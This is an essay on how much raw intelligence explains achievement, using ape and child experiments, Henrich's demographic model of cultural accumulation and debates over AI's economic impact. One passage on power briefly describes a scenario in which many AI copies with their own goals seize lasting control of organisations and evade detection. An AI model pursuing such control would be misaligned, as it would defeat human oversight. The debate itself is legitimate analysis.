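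On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of trials right, and the orangutans got 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the two ape species between 33% and 36%. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young children have a special talent for learning from and communicating with others, which lets them absorb everything else.

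The toddlers and chimpanzees had the same average score on the physical tasks, but the chimpanzees were about ten years old, and ten-year-old children would surely have beaten them easily. Herrmann and colleagues chose toddlers to test children before school could affect them, but a toddler's brain is also far from mature. We therefore can't determine from the study how much of the later gap comes from culture and how much from growth. Within the physical tasks, the children did better on three of the four about cause and effect, while the chimpanzees did better at using the stick and at adding quantities.

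The tests may also not be sensitive enough to detect differences in general reasoning. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* reports that baboons and macaques, whose brains are much smaller than a chimpanzee's, did about as well as apes on the same battery. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Either general ability hardly differs among these animals or the battery misses much of it.

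In a letter about the study, de Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008) questioned the social gap because the apes had to learn from an unfamiliar species. Apes that watch a member of their own group, or a human they have bonded with, can pass techniques on quite faithfully. Tomasello and Call (2008) answered similar criticisms by arguing that experimenters control for most such problems and that captive apes, especially those raised by humans, seem if anything to have more skills than wild ones. The true social gap may be smaller than the scores suggest, but it probably exists.

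### Explorers without local knowledge

Arctic expeditions allow a different comparison, between people with similar brains but different knowledge of the local culture. Sir John Franklin sailed for the Canadian Arctic in 1845 with two ships, 128 men and provisions for three years. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and every man died, in a region where Inuit families had lived for centuries. Limits to Learning points out that such expeditions lacked knowledge such as how to build igloos, hunt the local animals and make suitable clothes. Roald Amundsen's party of seven spent two winters on the same island from 1903. They learned from the Inuit to dress in skins and travel by dog sled, and they did well.

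Franklin's men were presumably about as intelligent as Amundsen's, so intelligence doesn't explain why their fates differed. But Franklin's party of more than a hundred needed far more food than Amundsen's party of seven, on land that supported only small groups. Franklin's men also had only a year or two to solve problems that the Inuit's ancestors had worked on for many generations. Their deaths show that hungry people can't replace a long tradition by reasoning for a short time, but they are little evidence of what much better reasoners, or the same men with more time, could have done.

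### How a small population could lose skills

If knowledge accumulates through copying, the number of people available to copy should matter. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a model of this, which works as follows:

1. Everyone in the new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one.
2. Most learners end up worse than that person, because complex skills are hard to observe and remember.
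3. A few end up better, through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment.
4. The best of the new generation becomes the person whom the next generation copies.

With many learners, somebody will probably surpass the old master, and the average improves. With few learners, probably nobody will, and the skill decays a little each time. In symbols, the average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

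Here α is how far a typical learner falls short of the master, β is how widely learners' results vary, *N* is the number of learners and ln is the natural logarithm. The table sets β to 1 and compares a hard skill (α = 7) with an easier one (α = 5).

| Learners | Change in the hard skill | Change in the easier skill |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| 500 | −0.2 | +1.8 |
| 1,000 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
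| 4,000 | +1.9 | +3.9 |

The hard skill needs about 616 learners to survive and the easier one about 83, so a population that shrinks from 1,000 to 500 keeps improving its simple tools but loses its complicated ones. Because *N* enters as a logarithm, each doubling of the population adds the same amount, about 0.7, and each extra person helps less than the one before.

### The dispute over Tasmania

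Henrich designed the model to explain why Tasmanians lost technology. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, they found about 4,000 people using only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and barbed spears. The Tasmanians' ancestors had also made bone tools, which became rarer and disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Henrich argues that isolation left too few people to keep the harder skills going.

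A cold climate doesn't seem to be the reason. The foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived somewhere colder and ate similar food, but had bows, nets, harpoons and sewn clothing. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. Their population was at least twice Tasmania's, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues rejected both the history and the model. Bone points, they argued, are the only tools the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and making one involved little more than breaking a long bone and grinding the end. The model predicts that the hardest skills are lost first, but long after giving up bone points, Tasmanians still made woven baskets, bark canoes and shell necklaces, all of which are harder to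 make.

This is a strong objection to Tasmania as a case of loss. Henrich's longer list mixes things the islanders may have lost with things they may never have had, and he accepts that archaeologists dispute whether the islanders ever fished. The contrast with the mainland still needs explaining, but we can't tell from one island whether population size was the reason.

Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people copy the best performer. Children in many small societies learn mainly from their parents, and if they learned only from them, population size would make no difference in the model. Henrich had partly answered this objection by noting that if people copy their parents most of the time and the best performer the rest of the time, skills change more slowly but the critical population stays the same. Population size also mattered much less when Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in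 *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, measured complexity by how much the parts of a technology depend on one another.

### Counting tools on Pacific islands

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea on ten island societies in Oceania by counting the kinds of fishing tool each had when Europeans first described them. Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii had about 275,000 people and 71 kinds. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool and more complicated ones, and contact with other islands seemed to help. But the pattern is loose. The Trobriand Islands had more people than Yap but fewer than half as many kinds of tool.

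Results elsewhere are mixed. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and only two found that it mattered. These were Kline and Boyd's study and *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), which covered 40 farming and herding groups. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food has usually predicted toolkits better than population size has. According to *Tool use as adaptation*, people in riskier places may need more specialised tools as insurance.

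Studies of a few dozen societies can easily miss a real effect, so six failures out of eight don't refute the theory. The two successes don't confirm its mechanism either, because neither study adjusted for specialisation. People in larger societies can specialise, and a full-time canoe builder gets more practice than someone who also has to hunt.

### Experiments on groups

Laboratory experiments can vary the number of teachers and hold everything else constant. Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues had volunteers learn to tie climbing knots or edit an image by studying the work of the previous "generation" of volunteers, and let some study more people than others. When the first generation were experts, skill declined faster and further among learners with fewer people to copy. In another test, after ten generations, the worst performer with many teachers beat the best performer with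 few.

Henrich and Muthukrishna conclude that the collective brain matters more than any differences among individual brains. The experiment doesn't justify such a general conclusion. It varied access to teachers a great deal, while the volunteers probably differed much less in ability than people in general. Whatever varied most was bound to get most of the credit, as in the example of the imaginary economist who compared two countries with identical people.

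Having more teachers doesn't always help. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, volunteers made paper planes after seeing one, two or four earlier designs. Planes flew further over the generations only when each learner saw a single design, and even then they improved no more than those of people working alone. Learners who saw several designs had better planes to copy but may have had too much to keep in mind. If so, a larger group helps only learners who can absorb the extra information, and reasoning ability and the number of teachers are complements.

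Too much contact between people can also hinder innovation. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* describes an experiment in which groups mixed ingredients for a virtual remedy. Partly connected groups found better combinations than fully connected ones because they pursued several approaches for longer.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to major inventions. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* criticises an experiment in which people finished jigsaw puzzles faster after seeing several partly completed ones. The participants were pooling pieces of one known solution. An inventor who combines ideas has to see that two things made for different purposes could do something new together, which may take more insight than copying.

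### Discoveries made more than once

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each thought of natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases and asked whether inventions were inevitable. Muthukrishna and Henrich explain these cases by recombination, since people who meet the same ideas are likely to combine them in the same way. Darwin and Wallace had both read Thomas Malthus on population and Robert Chambers on the history of species, and both had travelled among islands.

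The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that multiple discovery is the normal case. Once the necessary knowledge and instruments exist, several people are usually close to the answer, and many discoveries are credited to one person only because rivals stopped working on the problem when they read the announcement. Merton still thought genius mattered. He found 32 discoveries that Lord Kelvin and others had made independently, and it had taken about 30 other scientists, some of them great, to match him.

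Dean Keith Simonton replied in 1979 that chance could produce the same pattern. Of the 264 multiple discoveries Merton had examined, 179 had two discoverers and only 51 had three. Suppose people made each possible discovery at random, three times on average. Discovery would be close to inevitable, since people would miss only about 5% of possible discoveries, but cases with three discoverers would be as common as cases with two. If the average were 0.8, cases with two would be nearly four times as common as cases with three, much as in Merton's list, but people would miss about 45% of possible discoveries.

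That calculation isn't conclusive, because triple discoveries would also be rare if rivals stopped work when they saw a discovery announced. But it shows that many discoveries could be missed even when the list of multiple discoveries is long. Individual ability can also matter in Simonton's account, since abler scientists may try more combinations or recognise a good one more often.

The lists also depend on what counts as the same discovery. Carl Scheele, Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier are all listed as discoverers of oxygen. Priestley produced the gas but explained it with a theory that Lavoisier's work overturned.

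Multiple discovery is good evidence that discoveries seldom depend on one person. It is much weaker evidence that ability matters little, because the people who could have replaced Newton were not average. Suppose ten living people could make some discovery, and each has a 1% chance of making it in any year. The average wait is ten years. Losing one of them raises it to about 11 years, so each is nearly dispensable. But doubling their number to 20 cuts the wait to five years.

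### What culture requires of a brain

Human brains are about 3.5 times the size of chimpanzees' and use a lot of energy. Henrich and Muthukrishna believe they grew because people with larger brains could learn more from others. That makes brains essential to cultural accumulation. In their computer simulations, accumulation was also more likely to start among animals that were already good at learning by themselves.

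*Limits to Learning* reaches its "small to none" by leaving skill at learning from others out of individual intelligence. But raw intelligence, as defined at the start, includes the ability to learn, and a toddler who understands what a demonstrator is trying to do has more of that ability than a chimpanzee who doesn't. Children can also work out solutions without anyone to imitate, as *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours* found when it gave them problems based on 12 such behaviours.

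Ability also matters a lot in Henrich's model. How far learners fall short of the master (α) depends partly on how well they learn. In the table's example, reducing α from 7 to 6 improves a skill as much as making the population 2.7 times as large. Henrich assumes that all humans have similar cognitive abilities, so differences between societies in his model come from population.

Apes that grow up among people provide a more direct test. The bonobo Kanzi learned to communicate with a board of symbols and to follow many spoken requests. This is far more than any wild ape has been seen to do, but he never approached the language of an ordinary five-year-old. Muthukrishna and Henrich describe an experiment in which researchers left honey in a log for wild chimpanzees, with a stick already in the hole. Chimpanzees from communities that don't use dipping sticks ignored the stick or threw it away.

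The Tasmanians' toolkit was not much larger than that of some apes. *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports that the chimpanzees of the Taï forest in Ivory Coast use 16 kinds of tool. Yet the Tasmanians had language, songs and creation stories, and Henrich notes that European practices spread rapidly among them. They had the same kind of brain as the Europeans and could take up European culture, which no ape has done. Cultural accumulation explains differences among human societies much better than it explains the gap between apes and humans, whatever that gap implies for machines.

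Intelligence and culture are harder to separate when comparing individuals, because culture also raises test scores. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite a study of the Tsimane, who farm and forage in Bolivia. In villages with schools, older children scored much higher than younger ones, but in villages without them, age made almost no difference. Muthukrishna and Henrich infer that IQ mostly measures how much of a culture's stock of mental tools someone has acquired, and note that it correlates only about 0.20 with creativity. But creativity tests are a poor stand-in for invention. Among Finnish brothers, who had grown up with much the same culture and schools, the one with the higher IQ score was still more likely to become an inventor.

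## Arguments over whether the human record applies to AI

Apart from the tests on apes, all the evidence so far concerns people, who have similar brains, work for a few decades and can't copy what they know into anyone else. Using it to forecast the effects of AI takes an argument with several steps:

1. Among people, reasoning ability accounts for only part of achievement. Persistence, institutions and inherited knowledge account for much of the rest.
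2. The same would be true of minds far more capable than any person's.
3. AI supplies reasoning ability but not the other inputs.
4. The other inputs will stay scarce.
5. So even very capable AI will change society slowly.

The historical evidence supports the first step fairly well, although it doesn't show that extra ability ever stops helping. The next three steps are assumptions about AI. A forecast of slow change can still be right if one of them is wrong. If drug trials stay slow, for example, it hardly matters how far the AI's ability exceeds a person's.

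### Whether people span enough of the range

The AI researcher François Chollet made a well-known version of the argument in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He reasoned that if the brain determined how much someone could achieve, people with extraordinarily high IQs would solve problems everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world, which they don't. He thought intelligence depended on its setting. A gifted person 10,000 years ago, for example, had no writing and little to learn from. Chollet concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in today's world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person.

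Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), went through the essay line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His main objection is that humans are all nearly alike. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, and it could not have contained much complex machinery that other brains lack. If an ability needed ten separate parts and half the population had each one, only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten (0.5¹⁰), which is too rare for natural selection to favour the parts. Complex abilities therefore have to be nearly universal within a species. In an older essay at Read the Sequences, he criticises people who picture a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein as evenly spaced along a line, and argues that the last two have almost the same brain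 design.

This is range restriction on the scale of a species. If each unit of ability adds one unit of achievement, people's abilities have a standard deviation of 1, and the combined effect of luck, character and circumstances has a standard deviation of 5, then ability explains only about 4% of the variance in achievement between people (1 ÷ 26). But an AI with 50 more units of ability than the average person would achieve 50 units more, ten times the standard deviation of those other factors.

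The calculation assumes that the straight line continues for 50 units, which no comparison among people could establish. Yudkowsky's main evidence that much greater intelligence would achieve much more is the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. He says anyone who argues against superhuman AI should explain why the same argument wouldn't have ruled out humans, since the smartest chimpanzee never built a rocket. But part of that gap comes from accumulated culture. *Homo sapiens* existed for roughly 200,000 years before anyone flew to the Moon, so the human brain was not enough on its own.

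AI systems that clearly out-reasoned the best people in most fields, with the same access to laboratories and money, would test both men's premises. Yudkowsky would have been wrong to expect greater intelligence to keep bringing greater achievement if the systems achieved no more than those people, and Chollet would have been wrong to think that circumstances hold everyone back if they achieved far more.

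Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered with coin tosses. One simple rule estimates the chance of heads as

(heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2)

After four heads in a row, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 5/6 that the next toss will be heads. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the rule keeps giving about 1/2, while a person soon spots the pattern. By the no-free-lunch theorem, neither would beat chance if every sequence were equally likely. But the real world is full of patterns, so one method can be more general than another in practice, and the theorem doesn't prevent an AI from being better than people at most of the problems people care about.

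Chollet argues more convincingly that much of human ability lies outside the brain, in books, tools and other people. Yudkowsky replied with the example of Go. Players had built up their knowledge of the game over many generations, and in 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of it after three days of playing against itself. But the program had the exact rules and could play millions of games in that time, whereas nobody has the exact rules of a cell or an economy. The example applies best to mathematics and programming, where a computer can also check the answers.

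### Whether intelligence has an upper limit

In March 2026 Chollet also compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, in remarks that the economist Noah Smith quotes in a 2026 essay on his blog, Noahpinion. Once the ball is almost a perfect sphere, further work makes little difference. Chollet uses "intelligence" to mean how efficiently someone turns experience into new skills, a definition he proposed in 2019, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*. He accepted that smart people fall somewhat short of the limit of intelligence and that machines will have greater speed, more working memory and perfect recall, but he thought people could get most of these advantages from external tools.

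This argument assumes that human learning is already close to the best possible. A machine that learned unfamiliar skills from a tenth of the experience a fast human learner needs would refute that assumption. A high score on Chollet's own puzzles wouldn't be enough, because the machine may have trained on far more examples than any person sees.

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Alex Towell objects to Chollet's argument about tools. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only around seven at a time. Those 500 variables form 124,750 pairs, and a pattern that involves dozens of variables may not show up in any small group of them. His example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which scientists with supercomputers had struggled to do for decades. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is also an external tool people built. It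 learned from protein structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment, so its success depended on data as well as the ability to consider many variables together.

Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, asked why humans couldn't already be at the maximum level of intelligence. He also denied that intelligence is a single quantity. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, but that doesn't make it smarter than a person. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a recent philosophy paper, applies this idea to machines, arguing that neither an obvious mistake nor an excellent IQ score proves whether an AI has general ability. These are good reasons not to place AI beyond Einstein on a single scale of intelligence. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require such a scale, though, as long as AI far exceeds people in whichever abilities are limiting progress.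 Kelly also predicted that no AI would be general-purpose, which looks wrong now that the same models prove theorems, write software and draft contracts.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith also quotes, think the limit comes from the world rather than the brain. They think many tasks have a high *irreducible error*, which is the error that even the best forecaster can't remove because chance affects the outcome. Suppose a candidate really has a 70% chance of winning. One common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, so lower scores are better.

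| Forecast | Average score |
|---|---|
| 50% (no knowledge) | 0.25 |
| 60% (a decent human forecaster) | 0.22 |
| 70% (the best possible) | 0.21 |

The human has already made three-quarters of the possible improvement, and even a perfect mind could gain only the last 0.01.

However, the amount of irreducible error depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone with better polls from every district might see that the candidate's chance is 90%, and the best possible score would then be 0.09. Small advantages are also worth a lot to anyone who can use them thousands of times, as traders do. To their credit, Narayanan and Kapoor make a testable prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. A large and lasting AI lead on the same questions would be strong evidence against their view.

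Smith adds that even much better measurements improve forecasts of chaotic systems only slightly. If a small error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely extends a reliable forecast by only about ten days. This limits prediction more than action, since people can build stronger roofs without being able to forecast next month's weather.

### Training persistence and copying workers

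The third step assumes that AI brings reasoning without the other human qualities. Patel, who doubts that intelligence brings power, grants that a digital mind could have the same drives as a successful politician. Persistence may be easier to supply in machines than in people. An AI developer can reward a model for finishing long tasks and then run as many copies as its computers allow, while an employer has to find people who are already determined.

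Training of this kind requires a way to recognise success. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. Persistence in research includes knowing when to give up on an approach, as the scientists with long Howard Hughes appointments seem to have done, but that decision is hard to check when it is made. If agents keep improving at checkable tasks but still mismanage long, open-ended projects, developers will have trained only the simpler part of persistence.

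Copying AI could matter even if each copy were no cleverer than a person. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone has rarely made anyone influential, but thought that simulating a larger and faster population of average humans would speed up scientific discovery. A post on the blog Morning Coffee calls Chollet's argument "a recipe, not a restriction". If people achieve so much because they work in large groups with shared tools, as Chollet argues, developers could try to build such a group out of AI.

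Groups of AIs might also work together better than groups of people. Yudkowsky points out that people communicate slowly and that every newborn has to learn everything from the beginning. He cites the game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge, and one copy can pass all its notes to another.

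However, similar copies tend to miss the same solutions. If three people each miss a solution 20% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three miss it 0.8% of the time, whereas three copies with exactly the same blind spot all miss it 20% of the time. In practice, copies vary somewhat in what they try, and a firm could mix different models. The case for AI organisations depends on extra copies adding new ideas as well as more hours of work. It would be much weaker if results stopped improving after the first few dozen copies, even on problems that need no laboratory or other physical equipment.

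### Power, authority and trust

Patel argues that power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to work together, and much less from brilliant scheming. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. The steam engineer Richard Trevithick died poor, but a country with many people like him became a world power. By analogy, Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary markets, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

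One event in 2026 fits his view. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, and within hours the company switched them off for every customer. The models' abilities didn't affect the outcome. But the models weren't trying to stay available, so the episode is weak evidence about an AI that wanted to gain or keep power.

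Persuasion and management are also skills, and AI could learn them. The same point appears on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in the line "Charisma isn't a substance". A human candidate can meet only a small share of the voters, while an AI could hold a separate conversation with each of them. Much of this advantage would cancel out if rival candidates all had such an AI, so better persuasion would change who has power mainly when one side is far more persuasive than the others.

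A reader who replied to Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum described a more worrying case. In human societies, the planner's intelligence and the leader's authority have to be combined, and they often belong to different people. Thousands of nearly identical AI copies with their own goals could combine the two without first winning an election, and people might find it hard to detect or stop them. If an AI gained lasting control over a large organisation that nobody had put it in charge of, that would be strong evidence against Patel's view.

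*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes. Like Legg and Hutter's definition, this makes a highly intelligent AI powerful almost by definition. That makes the dispute look simpler than it is, because it is uncertain whether developers will produce such a system by making models better at reasoning. Patel thinks current training, which aims at valuable tasks such as coding, is only weakly connected to power.

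Even if he is right about power, it doesn't follow that AI will have little effect on progress. Trevithick had no political power, and people used his engines anyway.

### Experiments, water pipes and slow organisations

The fourth step, that the other inputs will stay scarce, doesn't depend on how intelligent AI becomes. Kevin Kelly used the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Cells take days or years to respond to an experiment, however clever the biologist is. Physicists 1,000 times smarter would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only because they leave something out, and someone has to check that the omission doesn't matter. Kelly expected AI to speed up discovery significantly, but not to produce instant results.

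Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments take time but think people overestimate how much this limits AI. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Einstein, who worked out relativity from remarkably little data. But Einstein started from centuries of other people's measurements, and astronomers had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919 to test his prediction about starlight. Physics also has unusually simple laws, so biology may offer fewer shortcuts. Researchers could compare how many experiments AI-led and ordinary projects need to reach a working drug or material. If AI-led projects consistently needed a tenth as many, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares, while similar numbers would favour Kelly.

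In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2025), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama extends the argument to politics. An AI engineer had told an audience that advanced AI would soon bring clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replied that everyone already knows what a good water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay more, unionised workers fear for their jobs, shopkeepers don't want their streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs make money reselling water.

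I think this is the most convincing argument for slow change, because more reasoning doesn't remove a conflict of interest, though it might help people find a way around one. A good negotiator can sometimes design a deal that compensates the losers, and a cheap household purifier would make the city's pipes less important. Yudkowsky says of bottlenecks in general that smart agents try to bypass them and often succeed. Fukuyama assumes that no plan, however clever, would get enough of the opponents to agree. He would have to give up that assumption if several cities that had been stuck for decades built working systems soon after adopting AI-designed plans.

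His claims about materials are weaker. He argues that China, America and Europe would soon run out of land, water and energy if they grew by 10% a year. At that rate an economy would be about 117 times as large after 50 years, which would be impossible if it needed 117 times as much of everything. But better medicines and software can be worth far more without using much more material. He also says that no amount of superintelligence could simulate how real objects behave, but engineers already simulate crashes and airflow well enough to build fewer prototypes, though they still build some.

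Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise organisations. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still "normal" technologies. Narayanan told Mounk in an interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that the effects will take decades, not months or years, because so many things have to go right between a new capability and its useful application.

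By November 2026 the two men, writing with Rishi Bommasani, expected AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still thought human and organisational change would set the pace, but Kapoor and colleagues now treat a bottleneck as the start of the analysis. If clinical trials hold back new medicines, for example, they ask how regulators could make trials faster, perhaps with more testing by computer. This makes the forecast less fixed, since bottlenecks that people can remove needn't last for decades.

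The forecast also assumes that AI has to enter the economy mostly through existing organisations. Patel's automated firms wouldn't have to retrain staff or reorganise departments, though they would still need customers, permits and insurance. If new, largely automated firms replaced established ones across several regulated industries within a few years, that would count against Kapoor and colleagues' view.

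### Large gains even if intelligence has a limit

Smith takes the possibility of a limit seriously. He notes that daily life has stayed much the same even though AI disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics. But he thinks AI could raise productivity greatly in three ways, even if it never surpasses people in intelligence by as much as people surpass dogs.

The simplest argument is about replication. The number of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling, whereas companies can build more data centres and robots whenever they have the money. Smith compares this to discovering how to manufacture more land in any city. The argument assumes that extra thinking stays valuable as it becomes plentiful. If firms had cheap AI to spare but no useful work for it, replication would bring much less than he expects.

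Another gain could come from *tacit knowledge*, the skills people have but can't write down. The mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for chip-making machines are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith says nobody at Zeiss knows the whole method, because each employee knows different tricks. China's lead in refining rare earths, a group of metals that are hard to separate, comes from four decades of similar know-how. He suggests that American refiners could record their workers with smart glasses, gloves and sensors, and use AI to keep suggesting small improvements.

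But a company that is behind can record only its own workers, not the Chinese experts it wants to match. It would have to rediscover many of the tricks by trial and error, which takes time and materials. Smith's proposal therefore works best where trials are quick and cheap. If refiners recorded everything for several years and their costs fell no faster than before, he would probably be wrong about how much of this knowledge sensors can capture.

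Smith's most ambitious idea is that some phenomena follow "cloud laws", regularities too complex for a person to understand but not chaotic. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind human language and made little progress. AI models then learned to produce fluent language without anyone finding such rules. Smith thinks plasma, turbulence or even economies might be similar, and that AI could learn to control them before anyone can explain them.

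Language may be an unusually favourable case, because people had already written an enormous amount of text for models to learn from. By contrast, there is only one economic history, and nobody can rerun it. Plasma control is a fairer test than economics, since laboratories can produce new data. If models trained on plenty of plasma data controlled plasma no better than existing physics-based methods, language would look more like an exception.

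Smith says these gains don't depend on how AI's raw intelligence compares with a person's. That is true of copying, but finding patterns that no person can find is a form of learning, which is part of raw intelligence as defined here. Smith is therefore closer to Yudkowsky than to Chollet on cloud laws.

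## Economic models of what more intelligence adds

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei tried to work out how fast science would move if reasoning were no longer scarce. He imagined AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs as millions of copies. He thought it wouldn't transform the world within days, because experiments and construction take time, but he also rejected the view that it would add very little. Economists have since built mathematical models of the question, which make it easier to see what each forecast depends on.

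### Amodei's limits on intelligence

The essay names five things that limit what intelligence can do or that it needs alongside it:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Experiments take time, as Kevin Kelly argued, and many have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Need for data.** More intelligence may not help without new measurements. Amodei's example, like Kelly's, is particle physics.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Chaotic systems would stay hard to predict, as Noah Smith also noted.
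- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments slow many changes. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

He expects these limits to matter most at first. Over time AI might find ways around all of them except the physical laws, for example by learning from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals.

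Amodei forecasts that AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of progress in the field. He thinks more capable researchers would make many more of these discoveries, because the same few people tend to make them, often on small budgets and years after they became possible.

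Those signs are weaker than he suggests. Scientists who make one great discovery also get better laboratories and students, which helps them make another. His main example of a late discovery is CRISPR, a gene-editing method based on part of a bacterial immune system. He says biologists had known of it since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see its use. Part of that delay was due to a lack of data, which he lists as a limit himself. Biologists noticed the repeated stretches of DNA in 1987 but recognised them as part of an immune system only in the mid-2000s, after comparing them with virus genomes that others had sequenced. Gene editing followed in 2012.

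He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Both would speed up progress at least a hundredfold, but some experiments take a fixed time and researchers have to repeat them, so a single year may be too short however many projects run side by side.

A footnote in *Machines of Loving Grace* says that AI will probably help to build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because the marginal returns to intelligence fall. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader objected that Amodei seems to assume, without giving a reason, that AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best people for 5 to 10 years. Falling returns wouldn't justify that assumption, because they would limit what smarter AI achieves without stopping it from getting smarter.

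In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeated his definition of powerful AI, including the caveat that the physical world's response time may limit it. But he now put the feedback loop of AI helping to build better AI near the centre of his argument. AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, and he thought it might be only one or two years from building its successor without people. In 2024 he had expected people to keep an advantage in physical work for a significant time, but he now expected AI to speed up robotics and doubted that physical work would protect jobs for long.

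He also wrote that the economy might grow by 10–20% a year. At 10% it would double in about seven years, and at 20% in less than four. In 2024, he had called 20% growth a "dream scenario" for developing countries. The new essay is mainly about AI's dangers and gives no calculation for the higher figure.

### Research as a set of tasks

Amodei's list doesn't show how much each limit matters. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a model that does this for a laboratory or research field with a fixed budget. He divides research into tasks, all of them necessary, and assumes that people can do any task while machines can do only some. The rate of progress is

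Ż = ζ × Z^φ × [average of r(j)^θ over all tasks]^(1/θ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z and Ż | The outcome researchers want to improve, such as survival with heart disease, and how fast it improves |
| r(j) | How much of task j gets done |
| θ | The strength of bottlenecks; it is below zero, and lower values mean stronger bottlenecks |
| ζ and φ | A constant, and whether progress gets easier or harder as the field advances |
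| γ | The share of tasks that machines perform |
| M and H | How productive machines and people are at their tasks |
| μ and w | The price of machines and the wage of researchers |
| s | The share of research spending that goes to machines |
| ρ | The fraction of today's human tasks that people still perform after AI improves |

When θ is close to zero, the tasks combine almost by multiplication, like the inputs of the hypothetical inventor described earlier. When θ is extremely negative, only the slowest task counts. Jones mostly uses −1, which makes the tasks combine like the stages of a project done one after another, so the total time is the sum of the stages' times.

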